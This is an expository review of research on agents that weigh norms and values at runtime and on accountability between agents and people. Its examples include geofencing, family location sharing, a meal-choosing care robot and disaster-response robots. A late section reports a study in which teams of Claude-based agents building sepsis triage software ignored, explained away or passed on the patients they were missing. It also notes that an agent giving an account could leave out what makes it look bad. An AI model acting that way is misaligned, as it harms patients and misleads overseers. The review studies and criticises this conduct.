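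In *Why do we Need Norm Sensitive Design*, Martin, Clancy and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should study norms as well as values. By norms they mean the rules and patterns of behaviour that a group already follows, whereas van de Poel's norms are prescriptions that designers derive from a value. They argue that value-sensitive design relies too heavily on Western values and on the assumption that values predict what people do. They cite a 1973 experiment in which trainee priests who were late for a talk failed to help an ailing man on the way, even when their talk was about the Good Samaritan.

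Martin and colleagues give the example of China, where ethical medical practice may require a doctor to seek consent from the whole family. A designer who valued autonomy and had worked only in the West might translate that value into a consent form for the patient alone. The form could meet its requirements and still not fit the way families make the decision. To catch such mistakes, Martin and colleagues recommend putting prototypes where people will use them and watching what happens, because people often cannot explain their own behaviour in interviews.

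Their main example, the 2021 crowd crush at the Astroworld music festival in Houston, is weaker. Ten people died at the festival, where metal barriers let people keep entering a packed section but made it hard to leave. Martin and colleagues point out that physicists can model fans slamming into each other in a mosh pit as particles in a gas, whatever the fans believe. This is a good reason to study crowds, but gas particles do not follow norms, and the deaths seem to have had more to do with density and exits than with any shared rule of behaviour.

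The argument about consent does not depend on that example, but it raises the problem of stakeholders' values again in another form, because a norm that everyone follows can still be a bad one. Martin and colleagues discuss using design to change norms such as binge drinking and genital mutilation. A designer who finds that families decide for patients still has to ask whether the patients would want them to.

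## Agents that weigh values and norms while running

Designers cannot foresee every situation in which their norms will apply, such as an ambulance crew needing a patient's records. Some agent researchers therefore wanted software to store people's norms and values explicitly and check them whenever it acts. The software could then set aside a norm when following it would defeat the norm's purpose. Such software would be a modest form of what Dignum called an artificial moral agent.

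### The geofence and the shopping trip

*Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* (van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, 2015), presented at AAMAS, sets out this idea for technology that supports people in daily life. Its main example is geofencing, which uses GPS to detect when someone, such as a child or a person with dementia, leaves an agreed area. A geofence for a child contains two norms. The boundary norm, which comes from a parent, is that the child should not leave the area. The alarm norm is that the system must notify that parent immediately if the child does leave.

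Suppose the other parent comes home early and takes the child grocery shopping. The child crosses the boundary, so the system alerts the first parent. The child is safe, and the alarm only causes anxiety. The system also ignores what anyone else wants. For example, a relative preparing a birthday surprise for the parent may not want the system to reveal where the child is.

The alarm fails here because its makers hardwired both the trigger and the response. They could add an exception for trips with the other parent, but they would soon need others for grandparents and school outings. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue that such exceptions don't solve the underlying problem, which is that the right norms depend on circumstances that keep changing. Dementia progresses, and people join and leave a family's circle. Whether a place is unsafe can depend on the neighbourhood, the activity and who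 else is there.

The proposed "socially adaptive electronic partner" stores its norms as data instead of fixed responses. People around its owner can add or change norms while it runs, if they have the right to. The partner can also consider the value behind each norm. On the shopping trip, it could reason that the alarm exists for the child's safety and that a trusted adult is with the child, and then decide how to handle the alarm.

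The quality of this reasoning depends on how well the partner knows the family. If the parents were separated and disputing custody, the first parent might especially want to hear about the same trip. The partner would need to know whom each parent trusts, as well as where everyone is.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues group the difficulties under interaction, reasoning and ethics. Interaction is difficult because people need a language for norms that is rich enough to describe their lives but simple enough to use. They also need to predict what the partner will do. Researchers who had earlier tried out personal assistants in an office warned that even an assistant that improved through learning could disconcert people by acting differently from day to day.

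The partner should work out whether it can comply with a norm before accepting it. For example, a caregiver who relies on an alarm needs to know if the phone often loses its connection. The partner should also anticipate violations, because people have more options before one happens than after. It might learn some norms by watching people, but the researchers suggest that people may have to state norms that affect safety.

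The partner should be able to break a norm to protect a more important value, for instance by releasing its owner's medical data after an accident to a helper who has no medical certificate. But it should also prevent misuse, such as a school using the geofence to catch children who skip classes. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues admit that letting people modify norms may create more opportunities for abuse, since a controlling husband with editing rights could add a norm that every visit his wife makes to a friend must be reported. They expect that nobody will ever solve these ethical problems completely.

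### Tests with parents and children

The 2015 paper presented a vision without testing a system. The tests came from Kayal's doctoral project at Delft, which van Riemsdijk co-supervised. In *Normative Social Applications*, Kayal (2017) studied location sharing in families with primary-school children.

The project began with six parents and six children in a Dutch town of about 30,000 people. The parents took home maps, cameras and notepads to record family life for three weeks, and both groups took part in discussions. Parents wanted their children to be safe, but both groups also wanted the children to do more on their own. A phone that constantly reports a child's location helps with safety but limits the child's independence.

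Kayal therefore let users make agreements, called "social commitments", about who should or should not share a location with whom, and in what situations. The concept comes from Munindar Singh's work on multiagent systems. For example, a father can ask his daughter Paula to share her location with him if she is in the park, and Paula can accept or refuse. In interviews with four children and four parents, Kayal found 12 statements about what people should tell each other, and the format could express 11 of them. The exception was a parent's wish for the school to report if a child did not arrive. The parent had not said how long the school should wait, which a program needs specified even though a person would probably guess it.

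In an online test, 416 people read short stories about families and used a menu to create a suitable commitment for each. They found the menu useful, but only about 62% of their answers matched the commitment Kayal had in mind. About 70% matched when the commitment was to share information with the person making the request or receive it from them, and 53% matched when someone else was involved. Some of the other answers were also sensible. When asked to keep a child's phone quiet at dinner, many people blocked notifications whenever the child was at home instead of between 6:30 and 8:00. This works at dinner but also blocks messages for the rest of the evening. If people can edit an agent's norms, they will sometimes write norms that do more than they intended.

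In the main experiment, 34 children aged six to eleven at three after-school centres tried two versions of an app, a week apart. In the basic version, a child chose which lists of people could see his or her check-ins. The other version added commitments. The children drew cards with small missions, such as going to a certain room and checking in, and then answered questions about how the app would affect their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant no change, the average for friendship was 6.8 with the basic app and 7.4 with commitments. For independence, the averages were 6.2 and 6.6. Answers to the two questions about family security did not differ significantly between the versions.

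A researcher also noted the children's body language at regular intervals. The children looked bored, frustrated or otherwise unhappy in 72 of 169 observations with the basic app, but in only 9 of 167 with the version that added commitments. The difference is large, but there was only one observer, who could have worked out which version a child was using.

These results come from real users but provide little evidence about family life. The children answered questions about what they expected to happen if they used the app, not what had happened. More than half of the mission cards could be solved with commitments, and Kayal acknowledges that this set-up gave the feature a chance to show its strengths. Parents did not take part, so the children did not have to negotiate with a worried mother or father.

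The app also did not weigh values. If two commitments conflicted, it followed the one the user had accepted most recently. Any benefit to the children therefore came from being able to make agreements with one another, not from the app reasoning about their values.

Kayal tested that kind of reasoning separately. If a girl has made a commitment to share her location when she is at the park and another not to share it between three and five o'clock, the app must break one of them when she is at the park at four. In an online study, 396 people ranked five values, created commitments for fictional families and rated how well each commitment supported each value. When two commitments could conflict, they also chose which should take priority. Kayal's model predicted that people would choose the commitment whose effects on the values best matched their own ranking.

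Knowing people's values improved the predictions, but knowing which commitment was newer and whether it required or forbade sharing improved them more. The best predictions combined all three. One possible reason is that a person's latest request, unlike a general ranking of their values, already reflects what matters to them in that situation. This would fit Liscio and colleagues' warning that people rank values differently in different contexts. For designers, following the latest instruction is therefore a serious alternative to reasoning about values.

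### Calculating a norm from values

Kayal's users had to write every commitment themselves. In *Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2019) proposed that an electronic partner work out norms from its user's values and update those norms when the values change.

The partner starts with a number for each action and each value. The number is positive if the action promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. Further numbers say how circumstances change these effects. If p(a, v) is the effect of action a on value v, and q(a, v, c) is the change that circumstance c makes to it, then the score of the action in a set of circumstances C is

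V(a, C) = Σ over v of [ p(a, v) + Σ over c in C of q(a, v, c) ].

For example, route A to the doctor may normally promote safety by 2. Late at night its effect on safety falls by 5, so it demotes safety by 3.

The partner turns these scores into norms. If an action is an optional part of a larger one, such as locking a bicycle after parking it, a positive score makes it obligatory, a negative score makes it prohibited, and a score of zero makes it permitted. If the actions are alternatives, the one with the highest score becomes obligatory and the others are prohibited. For example, if route B scores 1 at any hour, the user should take route A in general but route B late at night. When two norms conflict, the partner follows the more specific one, and it stores only norms that would change what the user does.

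This method can handle the shopping trip without a rule written for it. Suppose that notifying the parent promotes safety by 3 and demotes peace of mind by 1. The total is 2, so the partner must notify. If being with the other parent takes 3 off the effect on safety, the total falls to −1 and the partner must not notify. However, designers must have listed "with the other parent" as a relevant circumstance and given it a number, because an unlisted circumstance has no effect on the score. They still have to write a list, but of circumstances instead of exceptions. The new list may be shorter, because the same circumstance can affect many actions.

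Tielman and colleagues acknowledge assuming that numbers can represent how actions affect values, that a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another, and that circumstances act independently. The last assumption can easily fail. Rain and darkness may each make cycling slightly less safe, but together may make it much more dangerous than the sum of their separate effects. The framework also did not yet include priorities among values or the values of society, and the researchers had not tried it with users.

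### Choosing a meal

An agent can also use values to choose among its plans without norms as an intermediate step. *No Pizza for You* (2017), by Cranefield, Winikoff, Virginia Dignum and colleagues, added this ability to a BDI agent, which pursues its goals by selecting from stored plans. In an ordinary BDI program, the programmer often settles the choice in advance, for instance by the order of the plans in a file. The paper's example is a care robot that must provide a meal for an older person.

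The robot keeps track of how well each of the person's values is currently satisfied. Each value has a target, and its level of satisfaction falls over time if nothing promotes it, so a neglected value becomes more urgent. The programmer labels each plan with its effects on the values. The robot then chooses the course of action that minimises

Σ over v of sal(v) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²,

where T(v) is the target for value v, S(v) is its level after the plan, and sal(v) is how much the value matters to the goal at hand. Squaring the shortfall makes the robot concentrate on the values that are furthest below target.

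In one of the paper's situations, the four values matter equally and each has a target of 100. The current levels are 110 for desire (getting the food the person wants), 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The robot can heat a frozen meal, make toast, or buy a pizza from a local company or a cheaper multinational. Heating the frozen meal would change the levels to 120, 60, 73 and 35. This leaves shortfalls of 0, 40, 27 and 65, and the sum of their squares is 6,554.

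| Meal | Change in desire, health, wealth, sustainability | Remaining shortfalls | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10, +10, −7, +15 | 0, 40, 27, 65 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5, −10, −1, +20 | 0, 60, 21, 60 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20, −3, −20, +8.5 | 0, 53, 40, 71.5 | 9,521 |
| Multinational pizza | +20, −5, −10, −5 | 0, 55, 30, 85 | 11,150 |

The figures for the local pizza are averages because the robot does not yet know whether the weather will be good enough to walk there. By this calculation, the robot should heat the frozen meal. Cranefield and colleagues report that the local pizza was best in this situation. That does not follow from their printed formula and numbers, so there may be a mistake in the formula or the numbers.

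The robot's choice changes with the person's recent history. Suppose a week of healthy and sustainable meals has raised both of those values to 110, while wealth is still at 80 and desire has dropped to 50. The multinational pizza now has the lowest score, at 1,800, compared with 2,329 for the frozen meal, 2,466 for toast and 2,500 for the local pizza, so the robot orders from the multinational. Cranefield and colleagues want this flexibility. They point out that a person trying to lose weight can still eat cake on a birthday, and might walk to the shop to buy it.

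This approach makes sense for appetites but less sense for moral values. Because sustainability is above its target, the robot can lose five points of it without penalty. If honesty worked the same way, a robot that had told the truth all week could then lie without penalty. Moral values seem to need limits that hold however large the surplus, such as the norms in Sileno and Zurek's architecture. A food allergy needs the same kind of limit, since it should remove a meal from the list instead of lowering its score. The programmer could enforce this with the conditions that already determine when a BDI plan is available.

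A standard solver took about a quarter of a second to find the best course of action across the whole sequence of choosing, preparing and eating the meal. The researchers had not yet established how well the method would scale to larger problems. They also chose the numbers themselves, and no older person used the robot, so the example shows that the mechanism can be built but not that it would help anyone eat better.

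### Explaining a choice

One advantage Cranefield and colleagues claim for values is that a few of them can explain many different decisions. Three of the four researchers later developed such explanations with Galina Sidorenko. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues summarised the work in *Why Bad Coffee?* (2022). They start from research by Bertram Malle, who also ran the experiments on blaming robots. Malle found that people explain what they do by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings", which express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome.

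In their example, a visiting academic called Jo wants coffee. The kitchen machine is free but makes bad coffee and needs a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has good coffee in her office, and a shop sells very good coffee. If someone asks why Jo went to the shop, the program goes back through the options and reports what made the shop possible (Jo had money), what ruled out another option (Ann was out) and why the shop was better than the kitchen machine (Jo prefers good coffee to bad). The explanation draws on the same structure that produced the choice, so it gives the agent's actual reasons rather than a plausible story made up afterwards.

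The researchers asked people to rank explanations in two surveys. In one, 109 people ranked explanations for the coffee example. They preferred explanations that combined valuings with beliefs, and ones that compared the options concretely, such as by saying that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. They mostly disliked the bare statement that this was the best coffee available, except when the agent had gone to the shop, where the statement was true. The other survey concerned a software assistant. Of the four components an explanation could contain, valuings were most strongly linked to a high ranking.

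This evidence shows only which explanations people like. Winikoff and colleagues want explanations to help people trust a system as much as it deserves, but an explanation people like could make them trust a bad agent too much. To test whether explanations meet that goal, researchers would have to check whether people who read them become better at predicting the agent's choices or noticing its mistakes.

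### Reasons exchanged in a simulation

Agents may also have to justify themselves to others when they break a norm. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, give the example of Bella, who comes to the office without a mask because the office is safe and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella can tell her that the office is safe and keep her skin condition private.

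The researchers built agents that select their reasons this way and tested them in a simulated pandemic. In each simulation, 200 agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital. Half cared only about health and half only about freedom. When two agents met, each decided whether to wear a mask and gave a reason. The other agent accepted the reason if, given the new information, it would have made the same choice.

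Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies of agents. In the first, agents shared everything about their situation. In the second, they shared the rule they had followed. In the third, they shared the rule but left out private details irrelevant to either agent's values. The researchers ran each society ten times for 30,000 steps.

The selective agents had 60% of their reasons accepted, compared with 58% in each of the other societies. Their "social experience", an average payoff on a scale from −3 to 3, was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for agents that shared everything and 0.62 for those that shared their rules. They withheld a quarter of their private information, while the others withheld almost none.

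The difference in acceptance is large by the usual statistical measure, but that measure compares the difference with the variation between runs, which was very small. Two more accepted reasons in every hundred would be hard to notice in an office. The privacy result follows almost directly from the design, because only one society's agents removed private details. The researchers assigned the numerical payoffs for wearing a mask, following a preference or winning approval. Agents could also recognise each other's values, which people often cannot do. The simulation does suggest that agents can withhold irrelevant private details without losing acceptance, but it did not test whether people's social experience would improve, because no people took part.

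Choosing reasons to suit the listener also risks misleading them, even when the reasons are true. Bella's reason would mislead Alice if Bella dislikes masks so much that she would have gone without one even in a riskier office. Winikoff and colleagues largely avoid this risk because their explanations are meant to show how the agent decided, whereas Bella's reason is meant to get her decision accepted.

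### Run-time ethics in 2026

None of this research followed people who lived with an agent that weighed their values, so the benefit of such agents to their users is still unproven. The wider field also seems to be at an early stage. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (February 2026), Autili, Memon and colleagues consider software that monitors its surroundings and changes its own behaviour. They find that most approaches still fix the ethics at design time, as a set of rules or a single ethical theory. They want systems to treat people's ethical preferences as requirements that can change at runtime.

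Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment and has to balance the quality of its data against battery use, disturbance to wildlife and the privacy of people nearby. They use Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which law and safety rules impose, and soft ethics, which covers the choices that remain. The drone must never break aviation rules, but it can fly higher in the breeding season or collect less detail near houses.

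This resembles Sileno and Zurek's use of norms as limits and values as goals, and it would prevent some of the trade-offs that the meal formula allows. But it relies on the law to protect what matters most. If filming a garden from the air is legal, the drone treats the family's privacy as one consideration among several and may give it up for better data.

Autili and colleagues identify three challenges. First, even a clearly stated preference can have several reasonable interpretations, so they want designers to specify how a system should acquire and revise preferences and detect conflicts, instead of specifying the preferences themselves. Second, many values have no common scale, which counts against adding up scores as Tielman and Cranefield do. Third, the system needs a way to negotiate among everyone concerned, including people who never use it. Existing methods of automated negotiation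 deal mainly with prices.

Negotiation still requires comparing values, because the drone has to choose one flight path. The result depends on who takes part and what happens if they cannot agree. Negotiation may be fairer than a formula whose weights a programmer chose, but it is also slower, and the drone may have to decide in flight.

The paper sets out a research agenda and does not offer a concrete solution. The researchers plan experiments, case studies and, where appropriate, user studies. One open question is how a system can learn from feedback without letting people manipulate it, a problem close to the one van Riemsdijk and colleagues raised about editable norms in 2015. For example, if the drone avoids streets where residents complain, people who know this can complain often to divert it over their neighbours' gardens.

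## Accountability between agents and people

An agent that can override norms at runtime will sometimes do so wrongly, and the people affected will want to know why. Dignum made accountability one of her three principles, but a principle alone does not specify who may ask for an explanation, what they may ask about, or what should happen if the answer is poor. Other agent researchers have treated accountability as a relationship between two parties and have broken that relationship into parts that a designer can specify.

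### The parts of the relationship

*Designing for Accountable Agents*, by Stephen Cranefield and Nir Oren, cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of accountability. Cranefield, who also worked on the meal-choosing robot, and Oren searched several disciplines for what such conceptions have in common.

One of their main sources is Staffan Lindberg's account of political and financial accountability. In his account, an account-taker gives an account-giver some power to make decisions within a domain. The account-taker keeps the right to ask for a justification of those decisions and to impose a sanction if the account-giver cannot justify them. Suppose a shopkeeper lets a software agent order up to $500 of stock a week. The shopkeeper may ask why it ordered umbrellas, but not what it orders for a rival shop, which is outside the domain.

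Thomas Schillemans divides the accountability process into three phases. In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct. In the debating phase, the account-taker assesses the report and asks for more information, while the account-giver answers questions and defends itself. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides what should follow.

Elizabeth Gibbons distinguishes four remedies: redress, sanctions, compensation and a guarantee of non-repetition. If the shopkeeper's agent ordered 400 umbrellas instead of 40, redress would mean returning the surplus, and compensation would mean paying for the shopkeeper's loss. A sanction might be a lower spending limit. To guarantee non-repetition, the agent's makers might add a check on unusually large orders.

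Responsibility is a separate idea with two meanings. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. Backward-looking responsibility links someone to an outcome that has happened, and depends on what they could do, what they knew and what they intended. A courier has forward-looking responsibility for a parcel from the moment of collection. If the parcel arrives broken, the customer has to find out whether the courier or the packer has backward-looking responsibility for the damage.

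Causing an outcome does not by itself make someone accountable for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from Melvin Dubnick in which two people meet and later marry because a third person left a bus seat empty. That person helped cause the marriage, but nobody has the standing to demand an explanation from them.

### Traces and penalties

Some computer scientists have understood accountability more narrowly, as the ability to trace an action to whoever performed it. Friedman and colleagues' list of 13 values defines it similarly. Chopra and Singh (2018) argue in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* that traceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability.

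Accountability does not require traceability. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for a loss of privacy even if the attacker left no trace or the equipment failed, because the hospital owed the patient confidentiality. Traceability is also not sufficient for accountability, because people can act through others. If Alice gets Bob to open a file she is not allowed to see, a perfect log will record only Bob, but Alice is still accountable for the norm she broke. This matters especially for software agents, whose purpose is to act for someone else.

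Another approach equates accountability with the loss a party suffers for failing to act as expected. Chopra and Singh answer it with the example of Don, a nurse who may not give a patient a controlled drug without a physician's prescription. If Don breaks this norm, he may lose his bonus.

Their first objection is that the penalty changes the norm. Don is now accountable for "do not give the drug, or else pay", so once he has paid he owes nobody an explanation. Second, Don can remain accountable even when there is no threat of punishment. If Charlie's heart is stopping, Don may know that nobody will punish him for acting. His expected loss is then zero, but the hospital can still ask him what he did and why. Third, a sanction comes after the account, and it may be a reward. If Don's quick action saves Charlie's life, his colleagues may praise him for it.

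These arguments show that a penalty cannot replace an account, but it may still be useful. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. Without such an incentive, an agent that serves its own principal might have no reason to answer anyone else's questions.

Chopra and Singh's other main example, taken from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how accountability differs from blame. A mortgage lender's software increasingly favours white applicants over black ones, although it uses no racial criterion. In Chopra and Singh's version, the regulator, HUD, sees the pattern and calls the lender to account. HUD investigates and finds that the lender broke no fair-lending norm, did not foresee the result and was not negligent, so it clears the lender of wrongdoing.

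Finn was accountable throughout because it had to answer HUD's questions, but it was not to blame. HUD can still use what it has learned to close the loophole in the non-discrimination norms, after which Finn must change Algo or risk breaking them. HUD can also require lenders to monitor their results and report every quarter. If the results remain questionable but HUD cannot determine whether they are unfair, it may impose only the duty to monitor.

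A glass box of the kind Dignum's group proposed would not have detected the problem if its norms had the same loophole. HUD noticed it by looking at outcomes. The example also depends on HUD's legal standing to question Finn and its power to change the rules, which a rejected applicant usually lacks.

### Agreements to give an account

Chopra and Singh explain what an accountability relationship is, but a programmer also needs a way to create one. A group at the University of Turin has worked on this for several years. *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2018) starts from a weakness in how multiagent systems (MAS) are usually organised. A designer divides a large goal into smaller ones and assigns them to roles. An agent that takes on a role may not know every goal that comes with it, so the organisation can give it a goal for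 which it has no plan. When that goal fails, both have an excuse, because the agent lacked the means to achieve it and the organisation had no way of knowing this.

Baldoni and colleagues propose five principles that an organisation must meet before anyone can work out who is accountable:

1. All the interactions for which agents may have to account take place within a single organisation.
2. An agent can join the organisation only by taking on a role defined there.
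3. Before it takes on a role, the agent must know all the powers that the role confers.
4. An agent is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. An agent can state what it needs in order to reach a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject these terms.

The first two principles supply a context, which matters because the same act can deserve blame in one organisation and praise in another. They also limit how far an investigation has to search for causes. The others protect agents from answering for powers they did not know about or goals they could not reach. But they also make an agent accountable for the failure if it asks for too little and accepts an impossible goal, because it declared the goal possible.

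An example in the paper shows what the fifth principle is for. Carol hires Bob to fill the cracks in some old walls and Alice to paint them white. Bob uses dark filler because he already has a tin open. Alice now needs twice as much paint as she planned, so she cannot do a good job at the agreed price. She has failed to keep her promise, but Bob had no instructions about colour, and Carol had no reason to give any.

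Under the fifth principle, Alice could have made pale walls a condition of her agreement. Baldoni and colleagues represent such an agreement as a commitment C(x, y, p, q), in which x promises y to bring about q if p holds. Here x is Alice, y is Carol, p is "the walls are pale" and q is "the room is white". If Carol accepts, she takes on a commitment to supply pale walls. When Bob uses the dark filler, Carol's commitment fails, and Alice's never takes effect because the walls are not pale.

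This settles the dispute only if Alice thinks to mention the colour. Most fillers are white, as the paper points out, so she probably would not. Designers of software agents face the same difficulty.

The protocol, called ADOPT, turns the principles into two exchanges of messages. In the first, an agent learns about a role's powers and applies for it. In the second, the organisation proposes a goal, the agent states its conditions, and the two reach an agreement or drop the matter. Each message creates or changes commitments, which leaves a record of what each party has promised. Baldoni and colleagues want to automate holding agents to account but leave out sanctions, because suitable ones vary by field.

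Their later work concentrates on handling failures. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio (2019), in *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, noted that agent organisations lacked a systematic way to handle exceptions. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Multi-Agent Organizations*, address this with accountability agreements. They argue that sanctions are of little use when an agent has done its best but was stopped by something outside its control. The organisation needs to know what happened, and the information has to reach an agent that can act on it.

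An accountability agreement has four parts, A(x, y, r, u). Once the condition r is met, the account-giver x must tell the account-taker y about the task u if y asks. In the paper's example, a customer who has placed an order may ask Harold, a bakery owner, about any part of the work. But Harold does not make the bread. Mike kneads the dough, Bart heats the oven and bakes, and Sheila sells the loaves.

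The customer's right to an answer is of little use unless Harold can get the information. Baldoni and colleagues require every agreement to depend on other agreements, in a tree that ends with the agents who do the work. If the customer asks about the baking, Harold asks Bart. Baldoni and colleagues prove that if the tree is complete, an account of any part of the task can reach whoever is entitled to it. An agreement also stays in force after the first answer, so the customer can ask again.

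The group added these agreements to JaCaMo, a platform for programming agents along with their surroundings and organisation. In one program, Sheila sets the price of a loaf according to the flour but does not know which flour Mike used. Once the owner authorises her, she can ask Bart, who can ask Mike. The agreements also require Bart to report a baking failure to Harold, who is responsible for the recovery plan.

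This makes accountability a practical tool for keeping a system running, but it covers little of the judgment HUD had to make about Finn. Bart's account lists events in a format agreed beforehand, Harold's plan deals with a failure the designer had foreseen, and neither involves judging whether the bakery's rules are good.

### Agents that ask why

Cranefield and Oren agree with Chopra and Singh that norms and commitments matter, but argue that reasoning about these is only part of what an accountable agent needs. They consider the Turin group's method for the information phase sound and practical, but it assumes that the agents are fairly similar, share a view of the task and can settle matters with a single report. In an open system, agents from different makers may have different knowledge, plans and norms, so the account-taker will often need to question the report.

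They therefore want agents that can both give accounts and demand them. They illustrate the process with an imaginary earthquake, where a human operator supervises robots and drones sent by several countries. A delivery robot taking supplies to one zone blocks a rescue robot on a narrow route, so it gives way and takes a detour that will add an hour. On the detour it meets a hazard not marked on its map. Another robot has to come and clear the debris, which takes several more hours, and the condition of the wounded people in the zone deteriorates badly.

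The operator asks for an account, and the delivery robot reports the path it planned. When the operator asks why it did not take a more direct route, it replies that the rescue robot was in the way. The rescue robot confirms that it was on a high-priority rescue. The operator accepts this and asks about the rest of the delay, which brings up the uncharted hazard. The operator then asks why the delivery robot did not request a special mapping flight. The robot cites a norm that allows such requests only if the mission's priority is above 5 and the latest map is at least a day old. Its mission met the priority requirement, but its map was only two hours old.

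No robot had broken a norm. As in the mortgage case, the norm itself was at fault, which the operator discovered by asking a series of questions that nobody could have written down in advance. The operator lowered the age limit for maps from a day to an hour for all the robots. Under the new norm, a two-hour-old map would have justified the flight. As redress, the operator sent a large drone with the urgent supplies. The operator also told the mapping drones to postpone their maintenance checks so that they could fly more often for a week.

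The last decision, made to remedy one failure, causes another. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working because they have missed their maintenance. The operator's supervisor demands an account from the operator, who had not consulted a maintenance technician, and makes this consultation compulsory in future. The operator, who was the account-taker in the previous inquiry, is now the account-giver.

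Remedies can also accumulate. In the same story, a drone crashes because its battery drains quickly in the cold, and the operator orders every drone to allow for temperature before it takes off. Cranefield and Oren remark that perhaps only the drones from warm countries needed this. They compare the danger to what happens at universities that respond to each mistake by making all staff fill in more forms.

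An agent would also have to decide when an inquiry is worth making. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 25, the passenger has no grounds for complaint, even though a faster trip was possible. If the trip takes 31 minutes, the driver has missed the estimate, but asking why may not be worth the trouble unless the passenger has missed a flight. Cranefield and Oren conclude that accountability should depend on whether performance was good enough rather than the best possible.

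The account-giver has to record the situation, the options it considered and its reasons before anyone asks, without knowing which details will matter later. The entire record would overwhelm a human account-taker and might include other people's private information. The agent therefore has to select and summarise, which lets it leave out whatever makes it look bad. Cranefield and Oren treat this selection as an open research problem. They have not built agents that can do all this, but they propose a shared testbed, perhaps a simulated earthquake, where researchers could test the individual abilities.

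### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Current AI agents provide some evidence about what happens when nobody has clear responsibility for a result. Developers train the large language models that run these agents to behave well individually, but Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that a team of agents may act less safely than one working alone (*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). In November 2026, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models (*Aligning AI Teams*).

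In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No software could meet both goals on the test set of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to $1,445 even if the software discharged everyone else.

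The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money. In one setup, a single agent made the choice. In the ordinary team, a manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

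Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychological research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software on real data. When they noticed that it was missing patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Nobody looked after the result as a whole because the agents stayed within their assigned tasks, which is often sensible in other settings.

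The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager both wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The table gives the estimated gain in safety over the ordinary team, across all five models, for this task and a second one in which agents built a news recommender. Safety means the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

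| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain in points | News: gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also did not close the gap in the sepsis task, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

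Baldoni and colleagues' fourth principle helps explain the ordinary team's failure. The coders had each accepted a module but not the goal of catching sepsis, and the manager had the whole task but could not edit the code. The safety lead, by contrast, had both the duty and the power to act on it. The result also shows a limit of chains of accounts. Bart must look in the oven before he can tell Harold that the baking has failed, and in the ordinary sepsis teams, an agent noticed harm to patients in only about 27% of runs.

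To test their explanation, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Taking these three behaviours into account reduced the difference between the single agent and the ordinary team in the sepsis task from 24.1 points to 3.9, or by 84%. In the news task, the reduction was only 16%, which could have been due to chance. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious within their own modules.

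The explanation is therefore much stronger for sepsis than for the other task. Even there, the 84% does not prove causation, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but only observed the behaviours. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, but several other models had shown smaller gaps to begin with.

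These experiments concern forward-looking responsibility more than accountability. Nobody questioned the agents after a patient was missed, and no remedy followed. The reviews came closest to accountability, since a reviewer could refuse to approve a coder's work, but the reviews were unreliable. It would be useful to know whether a safety lead does better if it expects to justify the result afterwards, as Cranefield and Oren's proposal would suggest.

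### What a software agent can bear

An agent acting as safety lead can have a duty and explain how it carried that duty out. It is less clear whether the agent bears any consequences if patients die. Baldoni and colleagues write that a mere tool cannot be accountable, and that an account-giver must have control over what happens. A bank teller who hands over money in a robbery causes the loss but does not have to answer for it, because the teller could not avoid it. The group doubts that software agents have free will but thinks they can have control, which is enough for an agent to hold a role in one of the group's organisations.

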